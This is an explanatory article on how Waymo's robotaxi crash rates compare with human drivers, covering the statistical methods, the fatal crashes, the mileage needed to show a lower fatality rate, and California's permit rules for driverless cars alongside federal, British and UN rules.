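Nearly half of the avoided injury crashes are collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15, against 404 expected. The smallest percentage reduction is in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction at junctions. An earlier paper from the same team reported 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, and that percentage has hardly changed while the mileage has grown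 almost fortyfold.

### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Raw crash counts are a poor measure of safety. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, and it reported another 186 by early October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But its cars drove about 5 million miles there in 2024 and about 62 million in the next 18 months, so crashes per mile fell by at least half. Part of that drop is because in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor contacts.

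Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little. It then makes two adjustments.

The first correction is for crashes that people don't report. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the comparison would include nearly all of Waymo's injury crashes, because a robotaxi company has to report any alleged injury, but only about two thirds of everyone else's. The 32% is a national estimate, though, and may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than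 they are.

The second adjustment is for location. People crash more often in dense neighbourhoods, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by its own cars' mileage there. This matters a great deal in San Francisco, where Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives a baseline of 1.27, using the whole urban area around the city and neither adjustment. All three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers.

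The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of streets. With the IIHS rate corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%. Waymo's weighting is fairer, because a person driving the same streets would face the same traffic. But it can't account for the time of day, since the traffic estimates are annual averages.

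Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a robotaxi's crashes per mile with total crashes per mile makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. Waymo avoids this mistake by counting crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human-driven ones.

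Robotaxis are also often empty, which gives them an advantage in injury counts that has nothing to do with driving well. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 15 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars were in a crash with a known or possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 empty ones. If every car had been occupied and that difference held, injury crashes would have been about 40% more common. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes.

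Finally, the baseline includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. That makes it suitable for estimating whether robotaxis reduce injuries in today's traffic, but not for judging whether they drive as well as a careful person. The table shows how these choices affect the overall result, using a made-up rate for careful drivers.

| Change to the comparison | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
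| None | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 74% |
| Every Waymo car occupied | 75% |
| Careful drivers who crash half as often as average | 64% |
| All three changes together | 27% |

The last row is deliberately harsh, since dropping the correction is unfair to Waymo, and its cars still come out ahead.

### Analyses by insurers and journalists

Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by filtering the self-driving count rather than adding to the human one. They read the reports of 736 crashes from all self-driving companies between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, and counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which made the companies' record look worse.

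This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes.

The study also found that, in two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit each other. The interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the advantage isn't certain, but there is no sign of a large problem with robotaxis braking unpredictably and getting hit, which is a common complaint. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, 91% less often than human drivers.

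IIHS is independent of Waymo but had to use Waymo's mileage, because no other company publishes comparable figures. An error in that mileage is unlikely to change the conclusion, since Waymo would have to have overstated it more than fivefold to hide an average injury rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types, for every company that reports to NHTSA. This can't show how often the cars crash, but the results are consistent with Waymo's reductions in junction and single-vehicle crashes.

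Insurance claims are another way to check Waymo's record, because they include many crashes that are never reported to the police and depend on who has to pay. The first study of these claims covered 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims and 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers. The second, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo wrote both studies with the reinsurer Swiss Re, as NBC Bay Area reported of the larger one, so they are not fully independent.

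Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines Waymo's reports of 78 crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind in 48 of them, and someone ran into it in another way in 24 more. The collision with the child in Santa Monica was the only one in which a moving Waymo car hit somebody and was plausibly at fault. Waymo wrote the descriptions, so they may be favourable to it, but there is little room for interpretation when its car was hit while stopped at a red light.

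The cars' other possible mistakes mostly involved stopping. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. Two minutes later, an SUV tried to get round it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a Waymo car that was travelling at 35 mph. The car braked, ran over the teenager's foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A car should usually stay put after hitting someone, as the Cruise crash showed, but this one should have moved off the teenager's foot.

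Waymo's comparison leaves out the Golden Gate crash because nothing touched the Waymo car. This exclusion is reasonable because police data also omit vehicles that nobody hit, but it removes the kind of crash that a badly placed car is likely to cause. Only two of the 78 crashes were of this kind, so including them would barely change the totals.

### How many miles without a death

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more miles to show that a fleet causes fewer of them. The calculation is the same as for Tesla's injury record. If a fleet's expected number of fatal crashes is m, the probability that it has none is e^(−m), which drops to 5% when m is about 3. Driving n miles without a death therefore gives 95% confidence that the fleet's true rate is below 3/n per mile. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below 1.26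 deaths per 100 million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied this argument to self-driving cars. Human drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than 12 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them. Waymo's fleet, at over 4 million miles a week, now covers that distance in about 16 months.

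The required mileage rises as the fatality rate for human driving falls. The rate of 1.26 is for 2023, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) reports that the rate fell to 1.19 in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025. The 2025 rate raises the requirement to 272 million miles. The requirement would be 303 million miles at the rate for the first quarter of 2026, which was 0.99 according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026).

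Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June, almost exactly the target for 2025. But that target applies only if no one has died, and three people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars.

### The three fatal crashes

On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo car and a car behind it were waiting at a red light in San Francisco when an SUV hit them at high speed. The crash killed one person and injured five, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*.

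In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning right and fell into the road. Another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off (*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes the federal report on the crash).

The third death was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. A driver hit a man crossing the street, throwing him against a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reported that nobody considered the Waymo car at fault in any of the three deaths.

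Once deaths have occurred, the 3 in 3/n has to grow. For k fatal crashes, its replacement is the value of m at which a fleet that expects m fatal crashes has only a 5% chance of k or fewer:

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05.

The human rate also needs adjusting, because the national figure counts people killed on all roads, including freeways and country roads. A city fleet should be compared with how often human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes on similar streets. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 such involvements in about 222 billion miles of human driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

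| Fatal crashes so far | Value that replaces the 3 | Miles needed to beat 1.10 | Miles needed to beat 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 272 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 431 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 705 million | 352 million |
| 4 | 9.2 | 832 million | 416 million |

By the end of June, Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes over about 271 million miles in its five cities. Human drivers would have been involved in about six over the same distance, with a 6% chance of two or fewer. With two fatal crashes, Waymo would have needed 286 million miles to lower that chance to 5%, the usual threshold for concluding that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to report deaths separately.

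At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed the required 286 million miles in late July. The death in Dallas two weeks later raised the requirement to 352 million, which the fleet would have reached in mid-November. On 16 November, a speeding driver in Phoenix hit one of two stopped Waymo cars and went to hospital with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. A fourth death would raise the requirement to 416 million.

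Because it may seem unfair to count deaths that other people caused, the comparison can be limited to deaths caused by Waymo's cars and by the human drivers in the baseline. Waymo's total is then zero, and the upper limit on its rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles. If people cause half of the fatal crashes they are involved in, the human rate is also 1.1, so Waymo again only just reaches the threshold. On either count, Waymo's cars are probably involved in fewer deaths than human drivers, but the evidence is borderline by the usual statistical standard.

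Differences in street speed weaken the case a little further. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars spend more of their time on slow streets, where crashes seldom kill, the human rate for those streets is lower than 2.2. The three serious-injury crashes, against 58 expected, are much stronger evidence that Waymo's cars prevent severe harm, although slow streets also help keep that number down.

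### What crash counts leave out

In Dallas, a Waymo car ran a red light and drove through moving traffic. Waymo said the light looked "heavily dimmed" from the right-turn lane, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. The other drivers avoided the car, so there was no crash to count. For the same reason, the injury figures don't include the times Waymo cars passed stopped school buses or entered closed freeway lanes.

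How much this matters depends on how common the dangerous act is. Suppose the cars run a red light once every million miles, and one time in 20 somebody gets hurt. Over 271 million miles, that would cause about 14 injury crashes, which would already be included in Waymo's 183. The average therefore reflects frequent dangerous acts, but it may not reflect a rare one with a terrible worst case, such as driving into a closed freeway lane.

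Crash figures leave out harm from blocked roads. DeLatte (2026) reports in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that, after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo car and drive it out of the way of emergency crews. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies as a result, the crash figures don't include the death because there was no collision. Human drivers block ambulances too, but nobody has a baseline for how often.

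The total also mixes many versions of the software. Less than a fifth of the miles date from before 2025, so old software has little effect on the average. A greater problem is that a bad new release can go unnoticed in the average. If an update doubled the injury rate for four weeks, it would cause about 11 extra injury crashes but lower the overall reduction only from 82% to 81%.

There is no sign of a lasting decline in Waymo's safety. Its cumulative injury rate in Phoenix was 0.58 per million miles up to December 2025 and 0.56 up to June 2026, so the rate in the six months between must have been about 0.5.

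### New roads and mass failures

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars failed in many of the difficult situations that people handle. This argument is convincing for situations that arise every week, such as a driver running a red light. There is strong evidence, from several methods with different weaknesses, that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets of these five cities.

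Waymo's lower crash rate also seems to carry over to new cities. In Atlanta, its cars were involved in 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, against about 56 expected, even though they had so much trouble with the city's floods and school buses. But it takes time to drive enough miles in a new city to be sure. In Austin, the IIHS study counted two crashes in little more than half a million miles, a result compatible with anything from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many.

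The comparison can't show how Waymo's cars will perform on new kinds of road. It covers no freeways and hardly any snow, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts also see the restriction to mapped city streets as a limit. Waymo could not have predicted from 15 injury crashes at junctions instead of 404 that its cars would drive between cones at freeway speed.

Failures that hit many cars at once are better counted per year than per mile, because an earthquake is one event however many robotaxis are on the road. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver since 2020. By the same rule of 3/n, six years without a disaster in which its cars hurt many people at once would show only that such disasters happen less than once every two years on average.

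The average crash rate shows how bad a rare disaster would have to be to cancel out the cars' safety benefit. Waymo estimated in March 2026 that its cars were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. A failure that happened once a decade would have to cause about 460 such crashes to undo that. The blackout in San Francisco and the stoppage in Wuhan caused far fewer, so the risk of mass failure is a weak reason to doubt that the cars reduce injuries overall. It is a better reason to require specific proof that they can handle earthquakes and closed lanes, because safer junctions in Phoenix don't protect a road worker in a closed lane.

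## How California decides which cars may drive without a human

California requires evidence before a company may operate its cars without a human driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means driving outside a test programme. To charge passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Waymo had obtained all of these permissions before the DMV tightened its rules in April 2026.

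### From a test driver to paying passengers

Before a company can test on public roads, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to try its cars in controlled conditions that resemble those roads, and to decide for itself that they are safe enough. The company must also have $5 million in insurance or similar cover. Its test drivers must have held a licence for three years and have no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. The DMV reviews the documents, but the rules don't include a driving test for the software.

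In June 2026, 36 companies held this permit, down from a peak of 58, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Tesla also has the permit, but Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* reported that the company had logged no autonomous test miles in the state since 2019. Tesla's ride service in the Bay Area has a human driver in every car, so California regulates it as a chauffeured car service.

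Before a company may test cars without a driver, it must test them for 50,000 miles with a driver, throughout the operating domain it is applying for. It also reports the crashes, hard braking and system failures from its testing, and explains how the car contacts remote staff and how emergency crews can move it. Six companies had this permit in June. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) shows that their domains can differ greatly. WeRide could test only in San Jose and Santa Clara, by day and in no more than light rain, while Waymo could drive at any hour and any speed, in "all rain, fog, and other conditions".

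Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, began testing with safety drivers in December 2025 and without them on 24 November 2026, according to De Boer's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver*.

For deployment, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles of testing, without a driver. The company certifies that its system obeys traffic law and cannot drive itself outside its operating domain, and that it has a process for keeping the maps current. The DMV approves the application if the evidence convinces it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules set no maximum crash rate. In 2025, Waymo, Nuro and Mercedes-Benz held deployment permits. Mercedes's permit covered a Level 3 system that drives on freeways by day at up to 40 mph. The Assembly's counts of permit holders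 for 2026 are inconsistent, but Waymo runs the only large robotaxi service.

A deployment permit has no expiry date. A company must apply again, usually after 25,000 more test miles, to add an area, a type of road, new operating hours or another vehicle model, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. The rules do not require a new application for new driving software or a larger fleet. Under these rules, Waymo could have installed the August 2025 release, which made its cars pass school buses, without asking the DMV.

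The CPUC leaves road safety to the DMV and focuses on passengers. A company has to explain how it will help riders find the right car, reach staff and deal with a hostile person. It can carry passengers for free in a pilot programme before it applies to charge them. Only Waymo may charge for driverless rides in California. Zoox has pilot permits but can't charge there yet, according to IT之家's *加州全票通过决议* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026) reports that Zoox began carrying employees and their friends and families in Santa Monica in November.

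Dividing the work between two agencies can leave a gap in oversight. San Diego's public transport agency objected to Waymo's expansion because stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco blackout. CPUC staff replied in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that road safety was the DMV's responsibility. But the DMV had approved the expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout. The CPUC staff did ask Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, then approved the plan in August 2026.

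### What the April 2026 rules added

The mileage minimums and the requirement for a safety case at each step were new in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists standards for remote staff. Companies must train and certify each worker for each type of request. They must tell the DMV how they decide staffing levels, but the rules set no minimum, so a queue like the one during the blackout could form again. Workers may hold a foreign driving licence, so companies can keep using staff overseas.

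Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. Emergency officials can also send a message marking out an emergency zone, and the company has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it. The deadline covers only the order, so cars may take longer to leave, and a stalled car can't obey. A state law, SB 1246, will require on-site technicians from July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The law also allows fines of up to $10,000 for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, as IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reported.

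Police can now give a company a notice of noncompliance when they see one of its cars break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. A notice carries no set penalty, and according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear what the DMV will do with one. Notices could still be useful because they report scattered violations to an agency that can restrict the cars. Austin's school district could not restrict the cars and could only keep issuing tickets.

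The DMV also replaced its annual count of interventions by safety drivers with reports on mileage, system failures, hard braking and immobilisations. An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, on site or remotely. By that definition, most of the nearly 1,600 long stops in the blackout would go unreported, because only about 60 ended that way. A deployed robotaxi that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without crashing doesn't have to appear in any routine report, though the DMV can demand details once it hears of it.

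### Restricting part of an operating domain

Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023, the DMV had to get Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. Two months later, Cruise lost its driverless permit after a crash. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, area, road types, weather or hours, or require a human in the car.

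The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice before acting, but it can act immediately against an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that someone will suffer a severe injury before an investigation could finish. It used this power to bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026 while leaving the city service running. A company can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV lifts it once the company's data show that the problem has been dealt with.

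Restrictions work best when the failures are limited to places or times that a regulator can specify. A freeway ban keeps cars out of closed freeway lanes, and limits on hours, like those Austin's schools asked for, would keep them away from most school buses. But police officers may direct traffic on any street at any hour, so only a full suspension would remove that risk.

The DMV can also immediately suspend cars under an open federal recall of their driving system. Waymo's flood recall seems to qualify, since it still had no final remedy in early December, but the cars have stayed on the road.

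### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated operating domain. California requires a description of the safety case that covers hardware and software faults, hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, the safety of the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. Hazards that arise without a fault matter most for rare situations. For example, no part had broken when Waymo's cars drove between cones.

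Suppose a company claims that its cars stay out of closed freeway lanes. It might support this with narrower claims that perception recognises closures, planning gives them enough weight, and routing avoids the ones that road crews have announced. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results. A good reviewer then looks for ways the conclusion could be false even if all the evidence is sound. For example, the car might have approached every closure in the tests from the start of the row of cones, and never from a ramp halfway along.

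The rules suggest that companies explain how their testing covers "unknown unsafe" scenarios, or dangers that nobody has identified. A company can't list these, but it can estimate how many remain. A method devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good uses only the hazards already seen:

chance that the next hazard is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total hazards seen.

In the made-up city with ten kinds of hazard, a fleet that has met 200 hazards has seen each kind about 20 times, so the estimate is close to zero. In the city with 10,000 kinds, about 196 of the 200 hazards would be the only one of their kind the fleet had seen, so the estimate is about 98%. The method depends on the company noticing its hazards and sorting them sensibly, but a regulator would learn far more from it than from a statement that testing was thorough.

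The DMV may ask outside experts to review a safety case. But the company writes the description that the DMV receives, and the rules set no standard for how strong the evidence must be.

### Federal, British and United Nations rules

Federal regulators mostly act after cars are on the road. Carmakers certify their vehicles to safety standards that cover equipment, not how well a driving system drives, and NHTSA steps in when it finds a defect. In July 2026 it told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Legal 500. A federal strategy published in September creates no binding duties but includes plans for a first step towards performance standards. Companies need federal approval in advance mainly for unusual vehicles, such as Zoox's robotaxi without a steering wheel (Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for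 Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026)). The federal approach lets companies start sooner, but road users may be the first to encounter a defect. California's advance approval did not prevent this either, since Waymo had the state's permission when its cars entered closed freeway lanes.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires approval in advance and sets a more concrete standard than "unreasonable risk". Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a company is responsible for how they drive. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply for the driverless taxi permits introduced in May 2026, which require the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. San Diego wanted similar power, but the CPUC had already decided not to give cities a veto.

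Under United Nations vehicle regulations, which most European countries and Japan apply, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other countries accept the result. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers only Level 3 lane-keeping systems on motorway-type roads. In January 2026 a UN working party completed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it for a vote in June. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the company, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after approval. The tests would give the authority its own evidence, which California's rules don't require. Each country would still decide whether its traffic law lets the cars drive without a human.

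### Industry objections and the lawsuit over trucks

CBT News reported that Waymo drove more than 13 million test miles and secured seven approvals before it could charge for driverless rides. It also reported that Tesla criticised the DMV's draft rules. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and other supporters of Waymo's expansion told the CPUC that robotaxis could prevent injuries. If they do, delaying approval leads to injuries that could have been avoided. The CPUC approved the expansion almost nine months after the DMV did, though Waymo took two of those months to file its request.

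Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also opposed new CPUC disclosures of where and when their cars may drive, and Tesla called its operating areas a trade secret, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California*. The commission rejected these objections on 3 December 2026 and required some general details to be public. The secrecy argument is weak because companies must already give local authorities a list of the roads they will use.

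Truck developers welcomed the April rules, which ended California's ban on self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. Developers must drive 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before deployment, and up to 400,000 miles of each can come from other states. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to receive permits to test heavy trucks with a safety driver.

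Days earlier, the union Teamsters California had sued the DMV to get the truck rules repealed. The union says the DMV avoided a full economic study by using a process meant for rules with first-year costs or benefits below $50 million, and that it claimed self-driving trucks would eliminate no jobs. The union also says the DMV failed to consider the danger from vehicles up to 16 times heavier than Waymo's cars.

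The mileage requirements support the DMV's position on job losses in the first year, because a company that has to complete a million test miles will replace few drivers that soon. They don't rule out later job losses. The safety complaint is strongest for the later stages, since the trucks now testing in California still have a driver.

### What the required miles would reveal

If a car meets a hazard once every N miles on average, the chance that it meets it at least once in m miles of testing is

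1 − e^(−m/N).

| How often a car meets the hazard | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles | 13 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10,000 miles | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Every 100,000 miles | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Every million miles | 5% | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| Every 100 million miles | 0.05% | 0.5% | 12% |

The minimum for cars is therefore enough to expose trouble with double-parked vans or ordinary roadworks, but few rarer problems, and it can't establish that a car has a low crash rate. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets where it operates are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car with ten times that rate would still have a 15% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

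Meeting a hazard once may not reveal a fault in how a car handles it. Suppose a test car comes across a stopped school bus every 1,000 miles and wrongly passes one in 100. It would meet about 50 buses during the test and have a 61% chance of handling all of them correctly. A car tested in a dry season might never encounter a deep flood.

Some failures can't appear during testing, however careful the testing is. A later update can introduce a new fault, and a few test cars can't overwhelm a remote assistance centre as hundreds of cars did in the blackout. The DMV asks for the expected fleet size in the safety case, but a company can add thousands of cars later without applying again.
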